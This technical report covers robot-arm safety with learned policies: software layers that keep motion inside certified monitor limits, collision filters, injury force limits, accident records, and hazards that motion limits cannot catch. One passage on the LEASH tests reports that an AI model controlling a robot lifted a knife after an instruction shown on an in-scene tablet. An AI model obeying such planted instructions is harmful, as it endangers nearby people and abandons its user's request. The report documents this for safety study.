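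These methods work as long as the shield used in training stays in place. If a factory removes it and keeps only a certified monitor, the policy still commands 1 m/s with a person 1 m away, and the monitor stops the arm each time. A developer can check for this problem beforehand by running the policy in simulation without the shield and counting how often it exceeds the monitor's limits.

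## Can the motion software avoid triggering the monitor?

An integrator can put software between the policy and the certified monitor to keep the arm slightly inside the monitor's limits. The arrangement then has three layers:

1. A planner or a learned policy proposes a movement.
2. An uncertified middle layer slows or alters the movement so that it respects limits a little tighter than the monitor's.
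3. The certified monitor checks the arm's actual motion and stops the arm if it still reaches a limit.

The middle layer needs no safety rating as long as the safety case relies only on the monitor. If the middle layer crashes or miscalculates, the arm may reach a limit, and the monitor stops it. The fault delays production but doesn't reduce protection. The middle layer becomes a safety function and needs a performance level if the integrator starts to rely on it for protection, for example by moving a zone boundary closer to a walkway because the software always slows the arm there.

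The arm can resume without a reset after the middle layer halts it, so nobody may rely on that pause for protection when reaching into the cell.

Makers of industrial drives already use the ordinary controller to keep speed within the limit that the safety function monitors. *Interaction with other functions*, a chapter in a machine-tool control manual, describes a setting that caps the commanded speed at a percentage of the active safe limit. With the setting at 80 per cent and a safe limit of 1 m/s, the cap would be 0.8 m/s. The safety configuration's checksum does not include this setting, so a technician can adjust it during acceptance testing without changing the checksum. SEW-EURODRIVE's *SLS safety sub-function with MOVISAFE® CS..A* describes subtracting a fixed amount from the limit instead. In Schneider Electric's *SLS1 to SLS4*, the ordinary controller slows the drive, and the safety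 function checks that the drive reaches the lower speed in time.

### The gap between the two sets of limits

The gap has to cover the difference between the motion the software commands and the motion the monitor measures. A wider gap prevents more stops but makes every movement slower.

Suppose the monitor limits tool speed to 1 m/s, and the measured peak speed differs from the commanded one by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. The arm makes 1,270 movements a shift, the same as the number of learned movements in an uninterrupted shift at Kim and colleagues' workstation. Each movement covers 1 m and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², so at a top speed of *v* m/s it takes 1/*v* + *v*/2 seconds.

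| Gap | Stops per shift | Time lost per shift to the lower speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 m/s | 29 | 28 s |
| 0.06 m/s | 1.7 | 43 s |
| 0.08 m/s | 0.04 | 60 s |
| 0.10 m/s | 0.0004 | 78 s |

If each stop delays the robot by a minute, a gap of 0.08 m/s minimizes the total time lost. Real errors may include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, for instance when a tool snags and springs free, so the integrator should measure the peak errors on the actual robot.

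When a scanner activates a lower speed limit, the middle layer needs the scanner's signal as soon as the monitor gets it. Universal Robots' reduced settings take effect within half a second, so an arm moving at 2 m/s has to brake at 3 m/s² to reach 0.5 m/s by then. If the middle layer receives the signal 0.2 s late, the arm has to brake at 5 m/s².

### Slowing the arm along its path

The simplest correction is to slow the arm without changing its path. If the elbow would turn at 2 rad/s and the middle layer permits 1.2 rad/s, the software slows every joint to 60 per cent of its planned speed, so the tool still follows the same path. The accelerations fall to 36 per cent of their planned values. Slowing the arm does not help if the path leaves the permitted zone, because the arm can then only stop short of the boundary.

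Staying on the path suits policies that learn by imitation. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, note that a filter that pushes the arm off its path can bring it into situations missing from the demonstrations, where the policy is more likely to make mistakes. They studied diffusion policies, which produce movements by gradually refining random noise. Their software turns each sequence of actions into a smooth trajectory and slows or stops the arm along it when an object comes too close. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm does not in itself give it unfamiliar inputs.

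They simulated three handling tasks with a ball moving across the table. With a conventional controller and no protection, the policy succeeded in 91 per cent of runs. When the arm was slowed along its path, the policy succeeded in 69 per cent of runs under a rule that prohibited contact with a moving arm, and in 72 per cent under a rule that allowed contact of limited energy. With a filter based on a control barrier function, which could push the arm off its path, it succeeded in only 4 per cent. That figure comes from one filter on three tasks, and other filters of this type have done much better.

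Slowing also makes a task take longer, so a policy that estimates its progress from elapsed time can estimate it wrongly. Zhang and An found this problem with pauses.

### Building the limits into the motion

A planner can treat the monitor's limits, minus the gap, as constraints from the start. Römer and colleagues' software does this for a short sequence of target positions. It calculates the fastest trajectory that passes through all of them within set limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A planner that also chooses the route can avoid a singularity by keeping the elbow bent, whereas software that only slows the arm has to move through it very slowly.

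A policy that decides one step at a time has no complete route to plan. Kiemel (2024), in *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, solves this by giving the policy no way to command a movement outside the joint limits. At each step, the policy outputs a number *u* between −1 and 1 for each joint. The software calculates the lowest and highest accelerations, *a*(low) and *a*(high), that the joint could have at the next step and still be able to continue without ever exceeding a limit. It then sets the acceleration to

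*a*(low) + (1 + *u*)/2 × (*a*(high) − *a*(low))

Suppose a joint turns steadily at 1 rad/s, its speed limit is 1.2 rad/s, its jerk limit is 100 rad/s³, and the policy sets the acceleration 20 times a second. The acceleration can change by at most 5 rad/s² in each 0.05 s step, so *a*(low) is −5 rad/s². But *a*(high) is only 4.3 rad/s², because the acceleration must return to zero by the time the joint reaches its speed limit. The joint gains about 0.11 rad/s during the step and 0.09 rad/s while the acceleration falls. An output of 1 therefore takes the joint to 1.2 rad/s, and an output of 0.5 gives an acceleration of about 2 rad/s².

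Kiemel trained a simulated seven-joint arm to move its joints as fast as possible. At 240 decisions a second, the joints averaged 91 per cent of their speed limit, against a theoretical best of 92 per cent, and none of 1,000 runs broke a position or speed limit. When Kiemel instead penalized violations through the reward, 8 per cent of runs broke a limit with gradual penalties and 53 per cent with strict ones, and the arm was slower in both cases.

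The motion software's joint limits can be lower than the manufacturer's, so an integrator could set them just inside the monitor's joint limits. The software's limits apply to commanded motion, so the gap between the two sets of limits still has to cover the robot's errors in following commands. The software's limits apply to individual joints, not to the tool's speed or position.

Before the arm carries out an action, Kiemel's software simulates the action and then braking to a standstill. If the simulation shows a collision, the arm brakes instead of carrying out the action. In one test, the obstacles included four virtual walls around the workspace, which serve the same purpose as a monitor's zone boundaries. A trained arm reached 1.1 targets a second in this test, and the software replaced 1.6 per cent of its actions.

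Policies trained with this check learn to trigger it less often. When Kiemel added it to a policy trained without it, for a simulated humanoid's arms and torso, the software replaced 23 per cent of the actions. A policy trained with the check had only 9 per cent of its actions replaced and reached 2.01 targets a second instead of 1.86.

### Leaving the path to avoid people

An arm that cannot leave its path has to wait when a person stands in the way. Parma and colleagues measured what an arm gains by moving aside instead. They simulated a ceiling-mounted UR10e, a six-joint arm from Universal Robots, repeating a pick-and-place path near a person whose movements had been recorded. They ran the simulation for 15,000 seconds with each of three controllers.

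The baseline slowed the arm along its path according to the standard separation rule, which assumes that the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The other two controllers used the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and robot if the robot braked, and a control barrier function kept this distance above 0.25 m. One, a filter, chose the permissible acceleration closest to the one needed to follow the path, but didn't limit how far the arm could stray. The other, the path-bound controller, could also slow the arm along its path, and it limited how far each joint could deviate.

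| Controller | Laps | Time per lap | Waypoints reached | Mean path error | Mean speed scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speed limiting | 41 | 366 s | 100% | None | 0.15 |
| Filter free to leave the path | 994 | 15 s | 63% | 38 mm | Not applicable |
| Path-bound controller | 789 | 19 s | 93% | 14 mm | 0.81 |

The free filter completed the most laps but missed more than a third of the waypoints, so many of those laps would not have moved a part correctly. The path-bound controller missed 7 per cent, which is too many for a production line unless the robot can detect and repeat a failed pick. On the real robot, the mean path error was 23 mm for the free filter and 11 mm for the path-bound controller.

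The path-bound controller completed 19 times as many laps as the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with a mean speed scaling only about five times as high. The paper also gives the permitted deviation of the first two joints as 4.43 radians, or 254 degrees. This may be a misprint, since a limit that wide would hardly confine the arm.

More importantly for a factory, part of the gain comes from using a person's measured speed instead of the walking speed the standard assumes. If a person stands still 1 m away, the standard rule with Parma and colleagues' values permits 0.56 m/s, while the same calculation with a speed of zero permits 1.6 m/s. A certified monitor that enforced the standard rule would stop an arm moving at 1.6 m/s, so the middle layer would have to apply that rule too and would lose much of the extra speed. The arm could still gain time by moving aside. Parma and colleagues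 note that certified sensors that track people in real time are coming onto the market, and these could eventually let the monitor use measured speeds.

### Filters for vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movement. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) added a filter to one such policy, π0.5, without retraining it. Their software builds a three-dimensional map of the surroundings from depth sensors, then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. It uses this function as the control barrier function for hundreds of points on the arm. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds points around the held object.

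In 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles near the target or along the way, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23 to 91 per cent. Overall task success rose from 49 to 56 per cent, but the effect differed between groups of tasks:

| What the tasks varied | Success without filter | Success with filter | Success without collision, no filter | Success without collision, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
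| Layout | 57.8% | 72.2% | 19.2% | 66.5% |
| Instruction | 49.8% | 57.8% | 20.0% | 53.2% |
| Target object | 49.5% | 39.0% | 20.8% | 38.2% |
| Several steps in a row | 39.5% | 53.0% | 13.2% | 50.2% |

A simpler filter that protected only the gripper, and from only one obstacle, completed more tasks (68 per cent) but avoided collisions in only 73 per cent of runs. The two filters completed about the same share of tasks without a collision. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real Franka arm, which twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. The test shows that the filter runs fast enough on a real robot, but not how reliable it is.

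The software must constantly update the positions of moving obstacles. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses the policy's internal calculations to identify which object the robot is about to approach, and treats everything else as an obstacle. In simulations with a moving obstacle, this filter reduced the collision rate from 76 to 27 per cent, averaged over four groups of tasks, and left the average success rate at 69 per cent. With a filter that located the obstacle only at the start of each run, the collision rate was 71 per cent. Park and colleagues' filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow could still hit something.

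These experiments did not include a certified monitor. They counted collisions with objects, most of which such a monitor cannot detect. This kind of filter would reduce stops triggered by the monitor only if it also enforced the monitor's speed and zone limits. An integrator could add the zones by marking everything outside them as occupied on the filter's map.

### When no correction works

Sometimes no permissible action exists. If a person walks quickly towards the arm, every movement the motors can produce may leave too little distance between them. Parma and colleagues' path-bound controller then brakes as hard as it can, and Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop. In Parma and colleagues' tests on the real robot, the arm sometimes kept moving towards the person for a moment after the predicted distance had fallen below the minimum, because it could not reverse instantly.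 Wilkinson and colleagues note that avoiding a fast obstacle could require the arm to exceed its own speed limits. The certified monitor has to handle such cases, and it may well need to stop the arm.

The software can also fail to finish a calculation in time. Parma and colleagues' calculation missed its 2 ms deadline in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, about seven times an hour. Each time, the controller repeated its previous command. At 1 m/s, the arm moves 2 mm in one cycle, so a single miss matters little if the gap allows for that distance.

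A detour around one obstacle may lead to another. Parma and colleagues' free filter swung the arm into the operator's working area while avoiding the operator. In a cell with zone limits, a detour could also take the arm across a boundary and trigger another stop. The filter has to check all the limits together, including those on the elbow.

A correction that prevents collisions can still leave the task unfinished. In *VLPSA*'s tasks with varied target objects, the policy sometimes commanded the arm to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. In other runs the arm had to carry an object on a long detour, but the policy kept commanding the direct route. Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024), in *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, found a similar problem when they placed a new block in front of a simulated arm. Without correction, the arm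 reached its goal in every run but also collided in every run. Correction prevented all the collisions, but the arm then reached its goal in only 83 per cent of runs because it sometimes failed to find a way around the block. When the block only partly obstructed the route, the corrected arm always succeeded.

The software can avoid some of these failures by looking for another safe action before it brakes. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this significantly reduced the number of fail-safe interventions. If the arm still makes no progress within a time limit, it can end the attempt and return to a known position.

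### Evidence from production

No published study appears to have counted how often a certified monitor stopped the robot on a production line before and after a middle layer was added. Kim and colleagues' factory run used an uncertified monitor, and most of the other results come from simulation.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a study of two working cells at two companies. In each cell, a laser scanner stops the robot when someone enters a protective field. A large field lets the robot move fast, but people just passing through often trigger it. A small field causes fewer stops but requires a lower speed or harder braking. The team recorded people's movements with a camera over several shifts and replayed them to estimate how many stops each possible field would cause. They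 recommended the field with the least lost time, subject to a safety engineer's review.

In one cell, the recommended safety distance was 1.44 m instead of 1.74 m, and productivity across the two cells rose by an average of 9 per cent. Better-chosen limits can therefore save time in real production, but the team changed the monitor's field and did not change the robot's controller. They also did not publish how many stops occurred before and after the change.

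Bajrami and colleagues found only two companies willing to take part, and even those were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test. A middle layer helps here because it leaves the validated limits unchanged, although the integrator still has to check any new movements it introduces.

A factory could measure the effect by counting the stops for limit violations in its controller's log. If a cell had 20 such stops in the week before the integrator added a middle layer and five in the week after, the drop would probably not be due to chance. If the stops were independent and their rate hadn't changed, five or fewer of the 25 would fall in the second week only about 0.2% of the time. The factory would also have to record output and failed tasks, since a middle layer can prevent every stop by making the arm too slow to be useful.

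## What injuries can occur within the speed and zone limits?

Software that keeps the arm within its speed and zone limits prevents stops, but it doesn't prevent every injury, because those limits don't cover every way the arm can hurt someone. An arm can crush a finger at 50 mm/s, burn someone while standing still, or drop a part on a foot from the middle of its permitted zone. OSHA warns that even a robot with a payload of 3 kg can do very dangerous work.

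A taught program can also cause all these injuries, but generated motion makes them harder to foresee, even if the software makes no mistakes about its task.

### Speed, mass and contact area

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how engineers convert a tolerable force into a speed limit. They treat the arm and the body part as two masses, with the tissue between them acting as a spring. On impact the arm slows and the body part speeds up until both move together. At that moment the spring is fully compressed and stores the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost. If the arm approaches at speed *v*, the peak force is

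*F* = *v*√(*k*μ), where μ = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

Here *k* is the stiffness of the tissue, *m*ₕ is the effective mass of the body part, and *m*ᵣ is the effective mass of the robot arm, which is how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact. The arm's effective mass depends on its pose and on the direction of the impact. An almost straight arm barely gives way when pushed along its length, so it feels far heavier in that direction than sideways.

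The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 models a hand with a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. It limits sustained force on the hand to 140 N and allows up to 280 N during the first half second. The table shows the speed at which the peak force reaches 280 N, assuming that a hand against a fixture cannot move.

| Effective mass of the arm | Hand free to move | Hand against a fixture |
|---|---|---|
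| 2 kg | 1.5 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| 5 kg | 1.4 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| 20 kg | 1.3 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

When the arm hits a free hand, the arm's mass makes little difference because the hand is so light. If the hand is pinned against a fixture, the heaviest arm exceeds the limit even at 0.25 m/s, the highest speed permitted for teaching. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* criticises a rule in a 2024 draft of ISO 10218-2 that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, because heavy robots can exceed the force limits at that speed.

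A smaller contact area concentrates the force, which lowers the permissible speed. Suppose the skin tolerates a pressure of 200 N/cm². A flat surface of 1 cm² can then press with the full 140 N, but an edge of 0.2 cm² reaches the pressure limit at 40 N. Since peak force is proportional to speed, the permissible speed for the edge is 29 per cent of that for the flat surface.

These calculations are only approximate. According to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), ISO/TS 15066 lets engineers estimate the arm's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts, whatever the arm's pose. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that impact forces varied by more than 100 per cent within one robot's workspace. Forces were higher near the robot's base and at low heights,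 and the specification's formulas were sometimes too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough. In *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a study of how engineers interpret the specification, the measured force in one position exceeded the calculated force by more than 100 N, even with the best available estimate of the mass.

An average force below the limit does not make every impact safe either. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts at 0.4 m/s on a foam-covered measuring device. The average force was 98 N, and the researchers estimate it would have been 117 N without the foam, with a spread of 53 N. If that spread is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, about a third of impacts without foam would exceed 140 N.

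The force limits come largely from a study in which 100 healthy adults indicated when pressure at 29 places on the body began to hurt. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* reports that pain thresholds vary substantially even within small regions, so a limit measured at one point may not suit the whole body part. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 people, found that results differ considerably between studies because researchers use different contact conditions.

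### Neuromeka's energy calculation

Kim and colleagues calculated whether contact with the two arms of their soldering workstation could injure a worker. They compared the peak kinetic energy at the end of each arm when the robot had slowed to 70 per cent of its normal speed with the limits for SARA shield. The peak was 0.295 J for the right arm and 0.167 J for the left.

| Body region | Energy limit | Right arm, share of limit | Left arm, share of limit |
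|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 268% | 152% |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 60% | 34% |
| Lower arm | 1.30 J | 23% | 13% |
| Upper arm | 1.50 J | 20% | 11% |
| Torso | 1.60 J | 18% | 10% |

A movement that is acceptable if the robot hits a worker's chest is therefore far too energetic if it hits their face. Kim and colleagues consider contact with the face unlikely because the ends of the arms stay between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, below the average head height. But a worker leaning over the table to inspect a solder joint could bring their face into that range. Slowing the robot to about 43 per cent of its normal speed would meet the limit for the face.

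The result for the hand depends on the robot slowing down in time, which requires the uncertified neural monitor to detect the worker. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so at normal speed the right arm would carry about 0.60 J, which exceeds the hand's limit.

The calculation also assumes that the arm has a blunt surface and that the body part can move away, but one arm carries a soldering iron. For a sharp edge that could clamp a hand, SARA shield's limit is 0.02 J, and 0.295 J is about 15 times that. The right arm would have to slow to 18 per cent of its normal speed to meet this limit. The stop zone should halt the arms before someone reaches in, but again only if the neural monitor detects the hand.

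### Crushing at low speed

If an arm slowly presses a hand against a fixture and the hand's stiffness is 75 N/mm, the force reaches 140 N after 1.9 mm of compression, whether the arm moves at 10 mm/s or 100 mm/s.

A lower speed gives the robot more time to react. If the controller takes 0.1 s to respond to contact, the arm travels 1 mm in that time at 10 mm/s and adds 75 N of force. At 100 mm/s it travels 10 mm, which would add 750 N if the motors are strong enough and the tissue keeps the same stiffness. Detecting the contact helps limit sustained pressure, but according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* it is too slow to reduce the initial peak significantly.

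To prevent crushing, a monitor has to measure the contact force or the gap between the arm and the fixture. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* lists a force limit for clamping that applies at the tool and the elbow. The same motor torque produces a larger force closer to a joint. For example, a torque of 100 N·m produces a force of 125 N at 0.8 m from the joint and 500 N at 0.2 m. A person's forearm trapped near the robot's shoulder may therefore need separate protection.

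A learned policy may approach a fixture from any side, so the integrator cannot measure the force of every possible contact in advance. A zone limit that keeps the arm 100 mm from every fixture would leave room for a hand, but it would also prevent the robot from loading parts into the fixture. The integrator therefore has to use another safeguard, such as a guard or a scanner that stops the arm, to keep hands out of the gap between the arm and the fixture.

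### Sharp and hot tools

A sharp tool can cut skin at forces that would be harmless from a blunt one. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* cites tissue tests in which the standard's force and pressure limits were too high to prevent skin damage from sharp or edged objects when the tissue could not move away. In a later study of free contact, critical skin injuries began only at 5 to 20 times the impact speed.

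To protect people from a blade, a monitor would have to measure the pressure at the blade's edge, or combine the blade's shape and direction with the position of nearby hands. Some monitors can limit the tool's angle to keep a blade pointing down, but the blade could still cut a hand on the table below it.

Whether a hot tool burns someone depends on its temperature and its distance from skin. A soldering iron burns skin on brief contact even when the robot arm is at rest. A cover that retracts only at the workpiece protects people better than a lower speed limit, and it works with any motion software.

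### The gripper and the part it holds

Universal Robots states that its safety system does not protect the tool at the end of the arm or monitor whether the tool and its cable are working. A gripper can therefore crush a finger between its jaws while the arm is in a monitored standstill. To prevent this, a safety function would have to measure the gripping force and the opening between the jaws. Universal Robots also warns that a programming or wiring error can raise the tool's supply voltage from 12 to 24 V and cause fire damage, and speed and zone limits do not detect that error.

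If the gripper fails and drops a 2 kg part from 1.2 m, the part lands with about 24 J, 15 times the energy limit for the torso in Kim and colleagues' calculation. Detecting the danger before the part falls requires measuring gripping force, vacuum pressure or slip. Even then, the monitor would have to distinguish a fault from an intended release.

Zone limits do not contain a part after the gripper releases it. If the gripper releases a part 1.2 m above the floor while moving horizontally at 2 m/s, the part lands about 1 m away. It could hit someone outside the zone even though the arm never reached the boundary. A monitor would need the part's speed, height and direction at release to calculate where it would land.

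Tools can also throw fragments much faster than the arm moves. The rim of a 125 mm grinding disc at 10,000 revolutions per minute travels at 65 m/s. OSHA lists failing grinding wheels and other power tools among the causes of injury from flying objects. To prevent this, a safety function would have to measure spindle speed and detect damage to the disc, so integrators normally rely on a guard strong enough to catch the pieces.

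A long part can cause injury while still in the gripper. Universal Robots' speed limit applies to the elbow, the tool mounting plate and the tool positions that the integrator has defined. If the wrist turns at 2 radians per second and the tool centre point is 0.1 m from the wrist's axis, that point moves at 0.2 m/s. The far end of a gripped rod, 1 m from the axis, moves at 2 m/s and can reach 0.9 m past the tool centre point, possibly across a zone boundary.

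The monitor therefore needs the length and shape of the part and how the gripper holds it. If these vary, the integrator can configure the monitor for the longest possible part, but in a 4 m by 4 m working area, setting the limit back by another 0.9 m on every side leaves only 30 per cent of the area. A wrist-speed limit of 0.25 radians per second would keep the far end of the rod to 0.25 m/s, but it would also slow the robot when it carries short parts.

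### Arcs, fumes and fluids

Some hazards come from the work itself and barely depend on how the arm moves. OSHA's list includes welding fumes, harmful light, sparks, noise, arc flash and jets of fluid from burst hydraulic lines. Light and fumes can cross a zone boundary while the arm stays well inside it. The quantities to measure are welding current, fume concentration in the air and pressure in the hydraulic lines.

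A lower speed can make a process more dangerous. A 5 kW welding arc that moves at 10 mm/s delivers 500 J to each millimetre of the seam. At 5 mm/s it delivers 1,000 J, which may burn through thin metal and ignite something behind it. A signal that slows the arm therefore also has to reduce the arc's power or switch the arc off.

The integrator can usually control these hazards with extraction, screens and interlocks that switch off the process when someone opens the cell. These safeguards work equally well for taught and generated motion, as long as the software cannot start the process outside the protected area. Preventing that requires an interlock based on both the tool's position and the state of the process.

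### Accident records

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) classified 369 robot accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. A machine caught or crushed the worker in 52 per cent of them. Another 36 per cent were collisions, and flying parts or tools caused 3 per cent. Hands and fingers accounted for 31 per cent of the injuries and the head or face for 24 per cent, so the low energy limit for the face matters in practice.

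American data also include crushed hands. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mainly caused fractures to the legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and for collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs.

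Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths, 34 of them involving stationary robots. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power came into contact with the worker. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. Where the record described the maintenance, the worker was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Unnecessary stops can also bring people to the robot to do these tasks.

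Many less serious injuries have little to do with the robot's motion. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,076 claims. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58 per cent, overexertion 21 per cent, falls and slips 11 per cent, and exposure to harmful substances or environments 9 per cent. The diagnoses included 38 crushing injuries and 36 burns. In 202 claims the robot had no power, so a motion monitor could not have prevented the injury.

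These figures cannot show how often people are hurt while a robot respects its limits. The published counts do not separate accidents by whether a certified limit was active, what its value was, or whether the arm stayed within it, and some of the accidents predate electronic safety monitors. In 55 per cent of claims, Suresh and colleagues could not determine whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33 per cent they could not determine whether it had power. The records also lack the hours that people spent near robots, so an integrator cannot use them to calculate an injury rate and compare it with a performance level.

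Individual cases show more about the cause, although OSHA does not say whether a certified limit was active in the four accidents it describes. In one, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the robot struck the worker. Fixed speed and zone limits that allowed this path in production would have allowed it here too. In another case, a worker entered the cell during automatic operation, and the back of the arm pinned the worker against a post. If the arm was moving normally, such limits would also have allowed that movement. OSHA suggests inadequate guarding and the position of the post as possible causes.

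The other two cases are less clear. One robot made an unexpected movement while a worker was programming it, and another struck a maintenance worker's hand after a colleague accidentally switched on the power. A lower speed limit might have reduced either injury. An investigator would need the safety configuration at the time of the accident and the controller's log to tell whether the arm stayed within its limits.

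## Which mistakes of a learned policy can no motion limit catch?

When a robot runs a taught program, the programmer has already chosen the part, the tool and the order of the steps. The program can still crush a hand, but it will pick up the wrong object only if someone puts that object where the right one should be. A general policy makes all three choices from camera images and a written instruction, and it can choose badly while every joint stays within its limits.

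### Choosing objects as well as paths

For a taught program that moves one part between two fixtures, the integrator can list everything the gripper will touch or pass over, and work out what would happen if it dropped the part. With a general policy this list grows quickly. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, describe hazards between two objects using five spatial relations, such as one object being above or inside the other. With *n* kinds of object in the cell, the integrator would have to assess

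5*n*(*n* − 1)

combinations. That is 30 for three kinds of object, 450 for ten and 49,500 for a hundred. The count leaves out whether a cup is full, whether a cable is live and in what order the robot does things. A worker can also add an object that nobody assessed by putting a phone down on the bench.

*HazardArena* (2026) tests policies on pairs of scenes that call for the same physical interaction, which is harmless in one and dangerous in the other. A motion monitor measures only the movement, so it cannot distinguish the two. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts the hazards of learned policies into 13 categories. Some monitors can check for hazards such as excessive force and crossing a boundary, but motion monitors cannot check for others, such as bringing objects too close to heat or doing steps in the wrong order.

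### An open cup over live electronics

Suppose a policy moves an open cup of cleaning fluid across a bench by the direct route, which passes over a powered circuit board 0.3 m wide. The tool moves at 0.25 m/s, the permitted zone covers the whole bench, and the gripper holds the cup upright. The arm is well inside all its limits. If the cup slips, the fluid lands on the board and may cause a fire or an electric shock.

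A lower speed limit makes a spill less likely but keeps the cup above the board for longer (6 seconds at 0.05 m/s instead of 1.2 seconds). A force limit has nothing to detect, because the arm touches only the cup.

A zone limit can help if the board is bolted down. The integrator can exclude the space above it, but then the arm can't work on the board or carry dry parts over it. To apply the zone only when the cup holds fluid, the monitor would need a safety-rated signal for the cup's contents, and weighing the cup would not distinguish fluid from screws. If the board can lie anywhere on the bench, the monitor would also need a certified way to find it.

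A protective stop could even cause a spill if the arm is carrying a cup of liquid. When an arm moving at 1 m/s brakes at 5 m/s², the liquid's surface tilts by about 27 degrees. In a cup 80 mm wide, the liquid rises about 20 mm on one side, so a nearly full cup spills onto whatever is below.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of mistake on a real arm, in tests that used safe props and let general-purpose AI models control the robot. GPT-6 Astra was asked to put a cup of milk in a basket and carried it directly over a power strip. In one simulated test, GPT-6.1 Sol was asked to fetch a bottle of ketchup but lifted a knife instead, after a tablet in the scene displayed an instruction to put the knife in a person's hand.

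### Tasks completed unsafely

Success rates hide the mistakes that a policy makes along the way. Three groups counted such mistakes in 2026, mostly in simulated homes.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) added safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks. They tested 24 policies, 18 on tabletop tasks and nine on kitchen tasks, with three in both groups. A run counted as unsafe if it broke any of the limits (up to eight) that applied to its task. Fifteen of the tabletop policies completed more than 90 per cent of their tasks, but 18 to 28 per cent of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen, 38 to 56 per cent of each policy's successful runs were unsafe.

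More capable policies were not necessarily safer. Among five kitchen policies that Fan and colleagues tested on the same starting scenes, the success rate ranged from 43 to 82 per cent, but the share of safe runs stayed between 49 and 52 per cent. The absolute figures depend heavily on the chosen limits. The average share of unsafe successes in the kitchen was 71 per cent with a force limit of 100 N, 46 per cent at 200 N and 26 per cent at 500 N.

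In *SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two people watched videos of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 policy moving objects around a simulated kitchen and labelled 520 clear cases. The policy completed the task in 399 of them, but in 41 of those it also dropped or hit something. In some of these, the gripper let go too early and the object happened to land in the right place. Each annotator labelled different tasks, so the study doesn't show how often two people would agree.

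Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, built 97 simulated tasks that each contain a trap and at least one safe solution:

- In 27 tasks the hazard exists before the robot moves anything. For example, a coffee can supports a bottle, which the robot has to move first.
- In 40 tasks the hazard arises during the motion, for example when the direct route leads through a stack of cans.
- In 30 tasks the hazard is in the result, such as a bottle left too close to the edge of a shelf.

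They ran four policies 30 times on each task. With a plain instruction, the policies completed 34 per cent of the runs, and 71 per cent of those successes were unsafe. A general reminder to work safely reduced the unsafe share only to 70 per cent. When the instruction described the specific hazard, the policies completed 22 per cent of the runs, and 73 per cent of the successes were unsafe.

The unsafe share is much higher in *SafeStage* (71 per cent) than in *SafeCasa* (about 10 per cent), largely because every *SafeStage* task contains a trap. Neither figure estimates how often a policy would cause harm in ordinary work.

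### What a speed, zone or force limit would have caught

None of these studies included a certified monitor. The last column of the table is therefore the author's analysis, not a test result.

| Failure | Study | Share of runs | Limit that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force above 200 N | Fan and colleagues | 12% tabletop, 40% kitchen | Force limit, but often too late; a lower speed limit would soften impacts |
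| Another object pushed more than 5 mm | Fan and colleagues | 10% tabletop, 5% kitchen | Zone limit if the object has a fixed place; otherwise none |
| Held object tilted more than 15 degrees | Fan and colleagues | 13% tabletop, 47% kitchen | None of the three; a tool-angle limit could catch some cases |
| Object dropped | Kim, Lee and colleagues | 8% | None |
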